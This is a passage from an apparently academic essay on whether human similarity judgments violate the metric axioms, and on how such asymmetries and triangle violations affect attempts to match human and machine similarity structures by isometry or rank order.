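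Another program scored pairs of items with the formula (*x* − *y*)ᵀ*W*(*x* − *y*), learning the table of numbers *W* from examples. Scheirer and colleagues point out that this formula need not give a metric, because nothing requires *W* to be symmetric and positive-definite. But swapping *x* and *y* only changes the sign of both differences, so the score stays the same for any *W*. A system has to treat the two items differently to produce a score that depends on their order.

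Attention does this. It is the mechanism by which a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, moves information between the words in a prompt. The network converts the internal state at each word into a query and a key, using two different tables of learned numbers. The attention score from word *a* to word *b* is the inner product of *a*'s query and *b*'s key, divided by a constant. Suppose *a* has the query (1, 0) and the key (1, 0), while *b* has the query (0, 1) and the key (1, 1). Leaving out the constant, the score is

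- from *a* to *b*: (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1
- from *b* to *a*: (0, 1) · (1, 0) = 0

Attention scores are in one way a better candidate than cosines for the network's similarity relation. Paßler and Doerig's standard is that a structure matters only if later processes use it. The network uses its attention scores, but it may not use the cosines a researcher calculates.

Attention scores determine how much information one word takes from another, which need not have anything to do with similarity. A verb might attend strongly to its subject without resembling it. A large model also has many sets of queries and keys in every layer, and they can give different asymmetries for the same two words. Most language models read from left to right, so a word can attend to earlier words but not to later ones. In "How similar is North Korea to China?", "China" can attend to "Korea" but not the reverse. A researcher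 needs two prompts to compare both directions, and changing the prompt may also change the words' internal states.

A language model's next-word probabilities also depend on the order of the two items. One could compare the probability of "China" after "North Korea is similar to" with that of "North Korea" after "China is similar to". But the difference would partly measure how common each name is. It could also reflect people's preference for putting the prominent item second, which a model could learn from human writing without rating the similarities differently.

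So being directed is not enough to make attention scores or next-word probabilities a model's similarity relation. A better candidate would predict the model's own ratings in both orders, including for items the researcher did not use to find it. The researcher would then have to show that it affects those ratings. Ku and colleagues describe activation patching, which replaces the activity at one place in a network with activity from another run. If patching in the score from the China-first prompt moved the other prompt's rating towards the China-first rating, that would be evidence that the model uses the score to judge similarity. If the rating did not change, the asymmetry would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

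### Asymmetries learned from text

Language models can reproduce much of the structure of human similarity judgments without having the corresponding senses. Ku and colleagues describe experiments in which GPT-3 judged musical notes less similar the further apart they were, but more similar again at an octave, as people do. GPT-4's probability judgments also deviated from the rules of probability in the same general pattern as people's.

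A model that reproduced Tversky's asymmetries might have learned them from text. The pair North Korea and China is an especially poor test because it appears throughout the literature on similarity. A model could also have learned the general habit of comparing less prominent things with more prominent ones.

Invented items would rule out memory of particular pairs. A researcher could describe two fictional countries that share 4 features, give one 6 features in total and the other 10, and then swap which name goes with which description. If the asymmetry follows the number of features rather than the name, the model is using the descriptions. That would support something like the contrast model as an account of how the model compares things, although it could also have learned this way of comparing from text.

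People may also learn some of their asymmetries from language, at least for countries. Colours are more informative because people can compare them by sight. A researcher could take a model that accepts images, show it the nine colours used by Epping and colleagues as patches, in all 81 ordered pairs, and then repeat the test with colour names. If the human asymmetries appeared with the names but not with the patches, text would be the likelier source. If they also appeared with the patches, the researcher would still need to check that the model was not naming each colour and comparing the names.

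## Deciding whether a violation belongs to the experience or to the report

Even if people judge colour patches asymmetrically without naming them, we don't know where the asymmetry comes from. Suppose they rate red followed by orange as more alike than orange followed by red. The colours might look equally alike in both orders, and the difference might arise as people remember, compare and choose a number. Or the first colour might change how the second one looks. If the difference arises in judging, a researcher can correct the ratings and keep looking for an isometry. If the order changes how the colours look, the correction discards part of the structure the researcher wants to match.

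### Bias in the answers

Experiences can stand in metric relations despite Tversky's findings if each judgment combines a distance with something else. The simplest addition is a bias for each item. Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, gives a general form of this idea, which Holman proposed in 1979 and Robert Nosofsky reviewed in 1991:

*p(a,b)* = *F*[*s(a,b)* + *r(a)* + *c(b)*]

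Here *p(a,b)* is the reported similarity and *s(a,b)* is a symmetric similarity. The bias of *a* as the first item is *r(a)*, the bias of *b* as the second is *c(b)*, and *F* is any rising function. If *F* leaves the sum as it is, subtracting one order from the other removes the symmetric part:

*p(a,b)* − *p(b,a)* = *h(a)* − *h(b)*, where *h(a)* = *r(a)* − *c(a)*

All the asymmetry then comes from one number per item, so the asymmetries have to add up across pairs. If *a*–*b* is rated 1 point higher than *b*–*a*, and *b*–*c* is rated 2 points higher than *c*–*b*, then *a*–*c* must be rated 3 points higher than *c*–*a*. Nine colours have 36 such differences, and the model has only eight free parameters to fit them.

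To correct for bias, the researcher finds the values of *h* that best fit the differences and subtracts the differences those values predict. Suppose *a*–*c* and *c*–*a* get the same rating in the example, so that the differences are 1, 2 and 0. The best-fitting biases are 1/3, 1/3 and −2/3, which predict differences of 0, 1 and 1. The squared differences add up to 5, and the biases leave 3 of that unexplained. If real data leave more unexplained than random error would, item biases aren't enough to account for the asymmetry. Johannesson notes that Nosofsky discusses such cases.

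A good fit wouldn't show that the asymmetry arises in the answers, because Tversky's contrast model also makes the difference between the two orders of comparison depend on one number per item if salience adds up across features. That number could describe an answering habit or how prominent the item is in experience. To find out which, researchers need to change people's answering habits without changing the stimuli.

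Identification experiments make this possible. In the similarity choice model, which Nosofsky also reviewed, the probability that someone answers *b* when *a* appears is

*P(b|a)* = *v(b)η(a,b)* / Σ *v(k)η(a,k)*

The sum runs over all possible answers *k*. The similarity *η* is symmetric and equals 1 for identical items, and *v(b)* is the bias towards answering *b*. Suppose the only letters are E and F, their similarity is 0.5, and people favour the answer "E" by 3 to 1. When F appears, they answer "E" with probability 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. When E appears, they answer "F" with probability 0.5/3.5 = 0.14. The confusions are asymmetric, and people identify F as E more often than as itself. The researcher can still recover the similarity:

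*η(a,b)* = √[*P(b|a)P(a|b)* / (*P(a|a)P(b|b)*)] = √[(0.60 × 0.14) / (0.40 × 0.86)] ≈ 0.5

Johannesson reanalysed part of a 1978 experiment by Kornbrot, who used payoffs to encourage people to underestimate the loudness of sounds. Averaging the two directions of confusion gave an error of 12.24, compared with 0.19 for the choice model, on a measure that squares each error relative to the observed value. Incentives can therefore produce large asymmetries even when there is no reason to think they changed how loud the sounds seemed. The choice model did worse than averaging on confusions among 12 colours (0.70 against 0.31), but there its similarities had to come from points in a fitted space, which made it harder to fit the data.

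### Crowded regions of the space

Krumhansl suggested in 1978 that people make finer distinctions where many items lie close together. In her model, the reported dissimilarity is

*d′(a,b)* = *d(a,b)* + *αD(a)* + *βD(b)*

where *d* is an ordinary distance, *D(a)* measures how many other items lie near *a*, and *α* and *β* are positive weights. An item's dissimilarity to itself is (*α* + *β*)*D(a)*, so minimality fails whenever some items have more neighbours than others. If people focus on the subject, *α* is larger than *β*, and a pair seems less similar when the item in the more crowded region is the subject.

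The model can't produce violations of the triangle inequality, because the term (*α* + *β*)*D(b)* lengthens a detour through *b* but not the direct route.

Krumhansl supported the model by reanalysing Rothkopf's Morse code data. Among pairs of signals that were about equally far apart in a fitted space, people confused those in the crowded centre less often. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, objects that she estimated density from the same confusions she was trying to explain. Other properties also vary with density. In one digit dataset, a pair's density correlated at 0.77 with the number of features the two digits shared.

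Corter, a doctoral student of Tversky's, therefore varied the density experimentally. In his first experiment, 51 students rated pairs of ellipses. Everyone saw the same nine ellipses. One group also saw three near-copies of one of them, and the other group saw three near-copies of a different one. If crowding stretches the space, an ellipse should seem less similar to the rest of the nine when near-copies surround it.

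The predicted difference did not appear. Two more rating experiments, in which 49 students judged faces and 50 judged letter-like figures, gave the same result, as did one in which 52 students judged whether two briefly flashed figures were the same. In all four experiments, the difference was slightly in the opposite direction to the prediction and not significant. With about 25 people per group, these experiments could have missed a small effect, but they showed no sign of one.

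Corter then gave 24 people two tasks with block letters. Everyone saw C, H, O and E, plus either F and P, which resemble E, or Q and U, which resemble O. The extra letters had no significant effect when people judged whether two letters were the same. When people named a single letter, adding letters similar to E or O reduced confusions between that letter and the others. The effect depended on how many similar letters the answer had in the set, not on how many the displayed letter had.

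Corter concludes that density affects which answer people choose, not perceived similarity. If F and P are available as answers, they draw more responses away from "E" than from "C", much as Norway might draw choices away from Sweden. The evidence for this effect on answers is modest, since the results are significant only on a one-sided test. The test also has 61 degrees of freedom for 24 people, so it must treat several results from the same person as independent.

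### Experiences that vary from trial to trial

A stimulus may not produce exactly the same experience each time. *General recognition theory*, which Ashby helped to develop, represents each stimulus as a distribution of possible percepts instead of a point. UCSB's *General Recognition Theory (GRT)*, a page from his laboratory, describes it as a multidimensional version of signal detection theory, the standard account of how people detect signals in noise. Ashby and Perrin applied it to similarity in 1988. In a simple form, the similarity of *a* to *b* is the share of *a*'s percepts that a person would identify as *b*:

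*s(a,b)* = ∫ *fₐ(x)* d*x*, over all percepts *x* that the person would call *b*

where *fₐ* is the distribution of percepts that *a* produces.

Suppose *a*'s percepts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and *b*'s with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2. If the person answers *a* to every percept below 1.5 and *b* to every percept above it, they mistake *a* for *b* on 6.7 per cent of *a* trials and *b* for *a* on 22.7 per cent of *b* trials. This violates symmetry, with the more variable item mistaken for the less variable one more often than the reverse. Minimality also fails, because they identify *a* correctly more often than *b*.

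The asymmetry depends on the decision as well as the percepts. If the person moves the boundary to 1, both error rates become 15.9 per cent and the asymmetry disappears. So a researcher has to estimate the boundary and the variability separately, which takes many repetitions of each stimulus. In the studies of colours and faces described earlier, each person gave at most four ratings per pair.

If variability explains the violations, any two momentary experiences can still be a definite distance apart. The mistake would be representing each stimulus by a single point.

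### Attention to dimensions

Nosofsky's work on classification uses attention weights. In the version for separable dimensions, the distance between two items is

*d(a,b)* = Σ *wₖ*|*aₖ* − *bₖ*|

where *aₖ* is the value of *a* on dimension *k* and *wₖ* is the attention that the person gives to that dimension. Suppose two drawings differ by 2 units in size and 4 in brightness. With weights of 0.75 for size and 0.25 for brightness, they are 2.5 apart. With the weights reversed, they are 3.5 apart.

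With fixed positive weights on the dimensions, this distance is an ordinary metric. The model can therefore explain asymmetry only if the weights depend on which item comes first, and triangle violations only if they change from pair to pair. People learn to attend to whichever dimension helps them classify items, and they find this easier when the dimensions are separable. Changing weights therefore explain violations more plausibly for countries or drawings than for single patches of colour, whose dimensions are integral. But the weights can explain almost any result unless something other than the similarity judgments fixes them.

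Attention also makes it harder to attribute the violation to the report rather than the experience. Attending to brightness might change how two colours look, or it might only lead the person to give brightness more weight when choosing a rating, and the same formula describes both cases.

### Countries and colours

Tversky's best-known examples concern things people know about rather than sense. He assumes that people draw on their general knowledge of an object to compile a short list of features for the task at hand. The asymmetry between North Korea and China could then come from the facts people recall. Nobody has a sensation of North Korea, so these judgments can't reveal where such a sensation sits in a quality space. Tversky also reports that many researchers consider dimensions appropriate for colours and tones, and says that features seem more suitable for faces, countries and personalities.

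A structuralist about sensory experience can therefore set the countries aside. That still leaves the asymmetries for letters, tones, timbres and some colours. Johannesson also compared the two kinds of item directly. Six people rated every ordered pair of nine countries, and eight people did the same for nine colours ranging from magenta through red to orange. He fitted a model with one prominence *m* per item:

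*p(a,b)* = *s(a,b)* × *m(b)*/*m(a)*

| Items | Error when averaging the two orders | Error with prominence |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 0.154 | 0.043 |
| Colours | 0.216 | 0.033 |

By this measure, the colours were at least as asymmetric as the countries. But random error also makes the two orders differ, and the study had no repeated ratings to show by how much. The error measure also puts averaging the two ratings at a disadvantage. If they are 1 and 3, predicting 2 for both gives a squared relative error of 1.11, while predicting 1.2 for both gives 0.40. And the left-hand colour stayed the same for eight trials in a row, so people may have treated it as a standard.

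Pure red was not the most prominent of the nine colours, though it should have been if asymmetry in colour similarity judgments came from some colours being better examples of their category. Johannesson concludes that other properties must matter.

### When order changes the experience

Tsuchiya, Bruza and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum-like Qualia hypothesis*, argue that a violation can belong to the experience itself. They propose that attending to an experience or reporting it can change it, whereas standard models treat each experience as a point that exists whether or not anyone asks about it. They also complain that researchers who collect similarity ratings for both orders of a pair often average them to use multidimensional scaling. This averaging removes the asymmetry before anyone has studied it.

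Like the quantum model of colour similarity, their hypothesis borrows only the mathematics of quantum theory. It treats an aspect of experience, such as how visible a pattern is, as an "observable", a property with several possible outcomes. The sensory input and the person's attention make up the "state". The theory assigns probabilities to outcomes only for a given state. For example, a masked pattern under a particular instruction might have a 0.7 probability of seeming faint. A person's experience, sensory input and attention at one moment determine both what they experience and how they attend at the next. Tsuchiya and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't yet enough data to specify these dependencies. Until someone specifies them, the hypothesis doesn't predict in which order a pair will seem more similar.

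The order in which stimuli appear can change what people experience. If a target appears briefly just before a mask, people may not see the target, but if the mask comes first, they may see both clearly. This doesn't show that experienced similarity is asymmetric, because people can't compare the target with the mask when they don't see the target.

Colours raise a similar problem. Suppose red makes the orange that follows it look yellower, and orange makes the red that follows it look pinker. Someone who sees red first compares red with yellowish orange, and someone who sees orange first compares orange with pinkish red. The distance might be 3 in the first case and 2 in the second. A table that lists these distances by stimulus is then asymmetric, even though every distance between experiences is symmetric, because the two orders produce four experiences instead of two.

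Even if the order changes what people experience, the experiences may still form a metric space. Tsuchiya and colleagues make the stronger claim that some experiences have no definite character until the person attends to them. They distinguish this from ordinary uncertainty, which a cloud of points could represent.

An asymmetric rating can't establish this stronger claim, so they propose other tests. One uses an ambiguous figure that flips between two appearances. Let *p*₁₂ be the probability that it looks different at times 1 and 2, and define *p*₂₃ and *p*₁₃ in the same way. If the figure always has one definite appearance, then

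*p*₁₃ ≤ *p*₁₂ + *p*₂₃

because the appearance can't differ between times 1 and 3 unless it changed between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 3. This is a triangle inequality for probabilities. If researchers found values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, they would have to give up an assumption. Either the appearance was not always definite, or asking about it at one time changed what people saw later. The second explanation fits the idea that reports affect experience, but it doesn't require indefinite experiences.

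Tsuchiya and colleagues cite violations of such inequalities in decisions and in judgments of whether a face looks trustworthy, dominant and intelligent. They accept that people may infer these traits rather than experience them, and suggest repeating the test with colour, size and position. They warn that loopholes make it difficult to draw a definite conclusion. The inequalities are a more specific test than asymmetry, but so far they provide little evidence about sensory experience.

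### Kob's defence of similarity measures

Kob addresses Tversky's objection on behalf of researchers who match experiences to brain activity. To deal with context, he points to models that select and weight the dimensions of a space flexibly. As the attention formula shows, this allows a different metric in each context, but it doesn't explain an asymmetry within one context. Flexible weights can also make a match too easy to find. A researcher who chooses the weights that bring a machine closest to people should test the match on items that weren't used to choose them.

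Kob also considers the worry that people misjudge their own experiences when they rate them. He recommends measures that plausibly depend less on what happens after perception, such as reaction times or having people arrange items in space. But when people arrange many items on a flat surface, the distances between the items automatically obey all three axioms, so the method can't show whether the underlying similarities are metric, even if it may reduce some biases. Rosch's board task could reveal violations because it fixed one item at a time, and it produced asymmetries.

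Similarity measures based on reaction times don't have to be symmetric. In the masking experiments Kob describes, a researcher could compare the time to find a car among houses with the time to find a house among cars. A difference might still arise because cars are easier to detect in general. The bias correction would help here too, since it separates differences between single items from differences specific to a pair.

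Kob claims only that such measures approximate the structure of experience, and he looks for a degree of similarity between structures instead of an exact mapping. This is a reasonable defence of using distances to decide which brain area fits colour experience better. It gives less support to the conclusion that two systems have exactly the same experience, because a small violation could be just where they differ.

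### Whether likeness can have a direction

It may seem impossible for one experience to be more like a second than the second is like the first. If likeness consists of sharing properties, my experience of orange shares with my experience of red whatever my experience of red shares with it. Decock and Douven point out in *Two Accounts of Similarity Compared* that Tversky's model reduces similarity to identity in this way, since two items share a feature when a feature of one is identical to a feature of the other.

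Tversky says that similarity "should not be treated as a symmetric relation", but in his contrast model the shared features are the same in both directions. The asymmetry comes from giving more weight to the distinctive features of the subject of the comparison, which he attributes to the task people are doing. One can therefore accept the model as an account of judgment and still hold that experiences resemble each other symmetrically.

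A strict structuralist can't easily use the argument from shared properties. Strict structuralists hold that the relations between experiences fix the character of each one, so they can't start with the properties of red and orange and work out from those how similar the two are. They therefore need a separate argument that similarity is symmetric.

The answer also depends on whether people experience likeness itself, as Kleiner and Ludwig suggest for "less similar". Someone might see an off-red as falling short of pure red but not the reverse, and that experience has a direction. But "falls short of" could be a separate relation alongside a symmetric likeness. If people experience both, the structure should include both, and a single similarity rating may mix them.

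Decock and Douven show how to keep the symmetry axiom even when people's similarity judgments are asymmetric. They defend Peter Gärdenfors's account, in which each context selects its own spaces and distances. Comparing North Korea with China may set up a different context from comparing China with North Korea. The two judgments would then use different metrics, each of them symmetric. Decock and Douven are writing about similarity in general, but the same idea would work for experiences.

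If every comparison can have its own context, no set of judgments could count against the metric axioms. The proposal becomes testable only if the researcher says beforehand what changes the context and by how much. For example, a researcher could measure how much a red patch shifts the appearance of the next patch and use that shift to predict the asymmetry.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

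Researchers can first manipulate response bias, for example by paying people more for recognising some items than others. If the payments change the biases but the corrected similarities stay the same, the correction has separated response bias from similarity. An asymmetry that remains after correction, and appears again with new payments, is a better candidate for a property of experience, but it could also come from errors in comparing particular pairs, which biases for single items don't capture.

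Showing both colours at once removes their order, so if an asymmetry then disappears, it probably came from memory or from an effect of the first colour on the second. Varying the gap between successive colours could help separate these causes. With a longer gap, people remember the first colour less well, but it has less effect on how the second one looks. An asymmetry that grows with the gap therefore points to memory, and one that shrinks points to a change in appearance. The researcher could also have people adjust a separate patch until it matches the second colour. If the match varies with the first colour, that is evidence, independent of similarity ratings, that the second colour's appearance changed.

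To test the effect of wording, the researcher should keep the display the same and change only the question. Asking how similar the left colour is to the right one might lead people to look at the left one more closely, which could change its appearance. The researcher can avoid this by showing the question only after the colours have disappeared. If the answers still depend on which colour is the subject of the question, the difference must have arisen after people saw the colours.

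*Geometrical structure of perceptual color space* reports an experiment in which observers chose midpoints between colours. The resulting geometry depended on the mental representation that the observer used. When observers had no instructions about how to represent colours, the colours seemed to form categories without a natural order. An instruction of this kind seems unlikely to change how every patch looks, so the result suggests that at least some of the structure in colour judgments comes from the task.

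Tasks without ratings can show whether a violation comes from the way people use a scale. In Tversky's letter experiment, people made asymmetric errors in a same–different task, so rating habits can't explain every asymmetry. But other kinds of response can also produce asymmetries, as Corter's identification task shows. The strongest evidence for a difference in experience would be an asymmetry that runs in the same direction in ratings, errors and adjustments.

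Some tasks without ratings can't test symmetry. Choosing the odd one out of three colours, for example, involves no subject and referent, so it can't reveal an asymmetry between two colours. Komarova and Jameson (2013) gave 52 people this task in *A Quantitative Theory of Human Color Choices*. Distances in LAB, the colour coordinates mentioned earlier, explained 81 per cent of the behaviour across all colours but only 66 per cent for blues. They found that differences between or within observers could not account for the rest, which points to further factors that people share. These factors might include a violation of the metric axioms, or LAB might put the blues at the wrong distances.

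### Consequences for an isometry

If the violations come from item biases, an isometry remains a sensible criterion, but the researcher has to remove the biases first. Averaging the two orders isn't enough, because a bias that raises both ratings remains in the average. If biases add to the true distance, and people also rate each item against itself, the researcher can recover the distance:

*d(a,b)* = ½[*d′(a,b)* + *d′(b,a)*] − ½[*d′(a,a)* + *d′(b,b)*]

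Suppose people rate the dissimilarity of *a*–*b* at 5, *b*–*a* at 4, *a*–*a* at 1 and *b*–*b* at 2. The corrected distance between *a* and *b* is the average for the two orders, 4.5, minus the average for the identical pairs, 1.5, which gives 3. This correction also removes the density terms in Krumhansl's model. It assumes that the true distance between identical items is zero, and it fails if the end of the scale cuts off low ratings. A machine's ratings need their own correction because its biases may differ from people's. Its internal distances don't contain biases in answering.

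If percepts vary, each item should be represented as a distribution of percepts. A match would have to preserve the spread of each distribution as well as the distances between their averages. Two systems could have the same distances between averages and still differ in which items they confuse.

If one colour changes how the next one looks, each item to match is a colour together with the one seen before it. Nine colours, each seen after each of the nine, give 81 possible experiences and 3,240 distances among them. People can't compare most of these experiences directly, because showing two side by side changes the conditions that produced them. The researcher would need a model of how one colour affects the next, and would have to show the machine the same sequences. A network that processes each image separately has no such effects, so it could match people's experiences of single colours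 but not of colours in sequence.

If the experienced likeness of *a* to *b* differs from that of *b* to *a*, a symmetric matrix leaves out part of the experience. The pairing *f* then has to preserve both *d(a,b)* and *d(b,a)*.

If Tsuchiya and colleagues are right that some experiences are indefinite until someone attends to them, those experiences have no fixed distances for an isometry to preserve. One could compare the probabilities of outcomes instead:

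*P′*(*f(q)* | *f(φ)*) = *P*(*q* | *φ*)

for every outcome *q* and every state *φ* of input and attention. The machine would then need states that correspond to human attention, as well as responses to the same stimuli.

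## Matching by rank order

Triangle violations and the choice of link function both concern the sizes of the dissimilarities, or how much less alike one pair seems than another. A researcher can avoid both problems by keeping only the order of the dissimilarities. People and the machine then match if they rank the pairs in the same order, from most to least alike.

### Three ways to compare orders

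Spearman correlation replaces each dissimilarity with its rank and correlates the ranks. For *m* pairs without ties, it equals

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σδ² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)]

where δ is the difference between a pair's rank in one system and its rank in the other. If two systems order six pairs identically except that the two most similar pairs have swapped places, ρ is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94.

Spearman correlation ranks all pairs together, so it compares red–orange with blue–green even though they have no colour in common. Triplet agreement uses triadic comparisons, which only compare pairs that share an item. The researcher works out the machine's answers from its distances and reports how often they agree with people's. The link function then only has to be the same for pairs that share an item, not for all pairs. This helps with colours, because the diminishing-returns curve seems to differ between parts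 of colour space.

Ordinal embedding turns the comparisons into points, as non-metric multidimensional scaling does. Arias-Castro (2015), in *Some Theory for Ordinal Embedding*, defines the task as finding points *p* such that

‖*pᵢ* − *pⱼ*‖ ≤ ‖*pₖ* − *pₗ*‖ whenever *i* and *j* are more alike than *k* and *l*

The researcher can then scale these points and the machine's to the same size, because rank order contains no information about scale, and align the two sets by Procrustes analysis. Fitting points imposes the metric axioms, so this method assumes more than the other two.

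### What dropping the sizes repairs

Adding 3 to the averaged human judgments in the earlier three-item example turns 2.5, 3.5 and 9 into 5.5, 6.5 and 12 and removes the triangle violation. The order stays the same and matches the machine's, so the Spearman correlation is 1 with or without the added constant. The triangle violation therefore doesn't worsen the match under rank order, although under isometry it alone gave any metric machine a misfit of at least 6.

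Victor, Aguilar and Waraich, in *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments*, give a formula that repairs any symmetric table without first looking for its largest violation. It leaves zeros alone and replaces every other dissimilarity *u* with

*G(u)* = 1 + *u*/(1 + *u*)

The three original judgments become 1.71, 1.78 and 1.90. As noted earlier, values between 1 and 2 always satisfy the triangle inequality.

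The researcher also no longer has to choose a linear, exponential or Gaussian link, since all three put the pairs in the same order.

Matching by rank order accommodates violations of the triangle inequality by making the inequality untestable. If a person's experiences violated it, a machine whose distances obey it could still match their rank order perfectly. So someone who thinks the violations belong to experience itself should not accept a perfect rank match as evidence that the two share the same structure.

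### What it doesn't repair

Rescaling can't remove an asymmetry. In the three-item example, people rated *a*–*b* as 2 and *b*–*a* as 3, but a symmetric machine distance is always the same in both directions. If the researcher ranks all six directed judgments and enters each machine distance twice, the Spearman correlation falls from 1 to 0.92.

Triplet agreement does not detect this asymmetry. People find *b* closer than *c* when *a* is the reference (2 against 9), *a* closer than *c* when *b* is the reference (3 against 4), and *b* closer than *a* when *c* is the reference (3 against 9). The machine gives the same three answers, so agreement is perfect.

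This happens whenever the asymmetry comes from one number per item, as in the additive bias model described earlier. For the dissimilarity of a reference *r* to an item *x*, that model is

*D(r,x)* = *d(r,x)* + *p(r)* + *q(x)*

where *d* is symmetric, and *p* and *q* are the biases of an item as reference and as comparison. When people compare *x* and *y* with the same reference, *p(r)* is on both sides and cancels. Replacing it with *q(r)* changes none of their answers, but it makes the table symmetric:

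*d′(r,x)* = *d(r,x)* + *q(r)* + *q(x)*

Tversky's contrast model has this form if salience adds up across features. Triplet choices can therefore look perfectly symmetric even if every pair is asymmetric in the way he described. Researchers can detect such asymmetries only by comparing *a*–*b* with *b*–*a* directly.

Context can also change the order. If the shifts in Tversky's experiments with faces and countries reflected a change in similarity rather than just substitution, there would be no single human order for a machine to match.

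### Few items and many items

Rank order is a very lenient criterion for a small set of items. Three items form three pairs, whose distances can be ranked in only six orders, so a machine with random distances has a one in six chance of matching people perfectly. Even when the orders match perfectly, the items can form very different shapes. Distances of 5.5, 6.5 and 12 put the items on a straight line, while adding 7 to each keeps their order but gives 12.5, 13.5 and 19, which form a broad triangle.

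Rank order leaves less freedom in placing the points as the researcher adds items. Kleindessner and Luxburg (2014), in *Uniqueness of Ordinal Embedding*, proved a conjecture from the 1960s that the order of all the distances among a large but finite set of points approximately determines their positions, up to a similarity transformation. This can move, rotate, reflect or resize the whole set, but not change its shape. Arias-Castro showed that comparing distances from a shared reference point is enough, so triplets can recover the shape too.

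The reason is easiest to see on a line. If an item is closer to the right end than to the left, it must be in the right half of any arrangement that preserves the order. With enough items, one can repeat the argument for ever smaller parts of the line. *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding* (2019) gives a limit on the error that remains. If the line has length 1, includes an item at each end and has no point further than α from an item, every item is within

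2α[log₂(1/α) + 3/2]

of its true position, after a suitable similarity transformation. The table applies this to evenly spaced items.

| Items on the line | α | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 51 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 501 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The actual error may be much smaller, but for 11 items the limit guarantees almost nothing. Arias-Castro found that in more dimensions the error shrinks at least in proportion to the largest gap between items, if the data include comparisons between pairs with no item in common. Halving the gaps in a three-dimensional colour space takes about eight times as many colours, and going from 93 colours to 744 would raise the number of pairs from 4,278 to 276,396.

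When the points in a human pattern and a machine pattern densely fill the same kind of space, a perfect rank match comes close to preserving the distances themselves, up to a change of scale. Matching by rank order then loses most of the leniency that made it attractive.

These results assume that the items are points in a Euclidean space with a known number of dimensions. Without that restriction, we can infer very little from order alone. Adding a large enough constant to all the squared dissimilarities turns any symmetric table into Euclidean distances without changing their order, though *n* items may need up to *n* − 2 dimensions. For example, any ranking of the pairs among 93 colours would fit in 91 dimensions.

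The items must also fill a connected region. Suppose three animals lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line and two pieces of furniture at 100 and 105. Moving the furniture to 1,000 and 1,005 adds 900 to every animal–furniture distance but leaves the order of all ten distances unchanged. Adding more animals and furniture wouldn't determine the distance between the two groups, because nothing lies between them. Hues pose a different problem because they form a circle, which leaves the middle of the plane empty. *Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (2026) studies when rotations and reflections are the only changes that preserve the order of distances between points on a sphere.

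Rank order would not reveal the link function even with infinitely many items. One system's dissimilarities might grow in proportion to the distance between two greys, and another's with the square root of that distance. Both systems would still put all pairs of greys in the same order. The theorem recovers the positions of the greys, but not how fast dissimilarity grows with distance. So a rank match can't show whether a machine shares the diminishing returns that people's colour judgments seem to have.

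People's answers also contain mistakes. *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* accounts for them by assuming that each comparison has some probability of being reversed. People are more likely to reverse a close comparison than an obvious one, so a researcher who counts every reversal equally may mistake uncertainty about near-ties for a difference in structure.

### Testing the order for structure

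Rank order can show what kind of metric space would fit the judgments, although it can't refute the triangle inequality. Victor and colleagues use repeated choices about which of two items is more like a reference. They assume only that the item chosen more than half the time is closer to the reference.

Their symmetry test uses three items, each of which serves as the reference once. Suppose people usually find

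- *y* closer than *z* to *x*
- *z* closer than *x* to *y*
- *x* closer than *y* to *z*

With symmetric distances, these choices would require *d(x,y)* < *d(x,z)* < *d(y,z)* < *d(x,y)*, which is impossible. Reversing all three choices is also impossible. The other six of the eight combinations are compatible with symmetry, so random choices would pass three times in four. Even if every set of three items passes, a cycle through four or more items can still rule out symmetry.

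The test estimates, from a limited number of answers, how likely the underlying preferences are to be compatible with symmetry. Suppose people make each of the three choices above on four trials out of five. If all choice probabilities are equally likely beforehand, each majority choice has a 0.89 probability of matching the underlying preference, and the probability that the three preferences are compatible with symmetry is 0.29. If the third choice goes the other way on four trials out of five, that probability is 0.90. The symmetry index is the average natural logarithm of these compatibility probabilities, so it is 0 for perfect compatibility and −0.29 when there are no data.

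The second test is for an ultrametric, the kind of distance that a strict hierarchy produces. Among any three items, the two largest distances must be equal. In a family tree of species, for instance, a lion and a tiger are equally far from a trout. People asked which of the two is more similar to the trout would then have to choose each exactly half the time, which no finite experiment can establish. The index therefore measures how quickly the data's compatibility with an ultrametric grows if one allows a small share of exact ties. A value above 0 means the data are more hierarchical than unstructured choices would be.

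An additive tree is less strict. The distance between two items is the length of the path between them along the branches, and branches may have different lengths. There are three ways to divide any four items into two pairs, and each gives a sum of the two within-pair distances. In an additive tree, the two largest sums must be equal.

Researchers can't add distances if they know only their order, but the order can still rule out a tree. In a square, each diagonal is longer than any side, so the sum of the diagonals exceeds the sum of either pair of opposite sides under any link function that keeps the order. Points on a straight line are always compatible with a tree, because a line is a tree without side branches. The index is again 0 for perfect compatibility and −0.41 without data.

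Victor and colleagues applied the tests to three small experiments. In two, people ranked eight items by similarity to a reference, which gave 28,000 comparisons per person. In the third, participants chose the odd one out of three grey discs by brightness. Two of the participants also co-wrote the paper.

| Items | People | Symmetry | Ultrametric | Additive tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data | – | −0.29 | 0 | −0.41 |
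| 25 black-and-white textures | 4 | usually above −0.1 | usually −0.25 or lower | above −0.41 |
| 24 photographs of faces | 2 | usually above −0.1 | below 0 | about −0.41 |
| 16 discs with black or white surrounds | 3 | close to 0 | below 0 | above −0.17 |

Smaller sets of items were more informative. Similarity judgments were more tree-like for 13 textures that varied along a single dimension than for 13 that formed two arms of a narrow V, as expected if the ends of the arms look alike. Judgments of the full set of faces weren't hierarchical, but judgments of the eight faces within each age group were. Each group contained two photographs of each of two men and two women, so people may have grouped the photographs by person and then by sex.

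Discs with the same surround fitted a single scale of brightness. For sets that mixed black and white surrounds, one participant's tree index was between −0.26 and −0.17, while another's was between −0.08 and −0.03. The surround may add a second dimension for some people but not others, and pooling their data would hide this difference.

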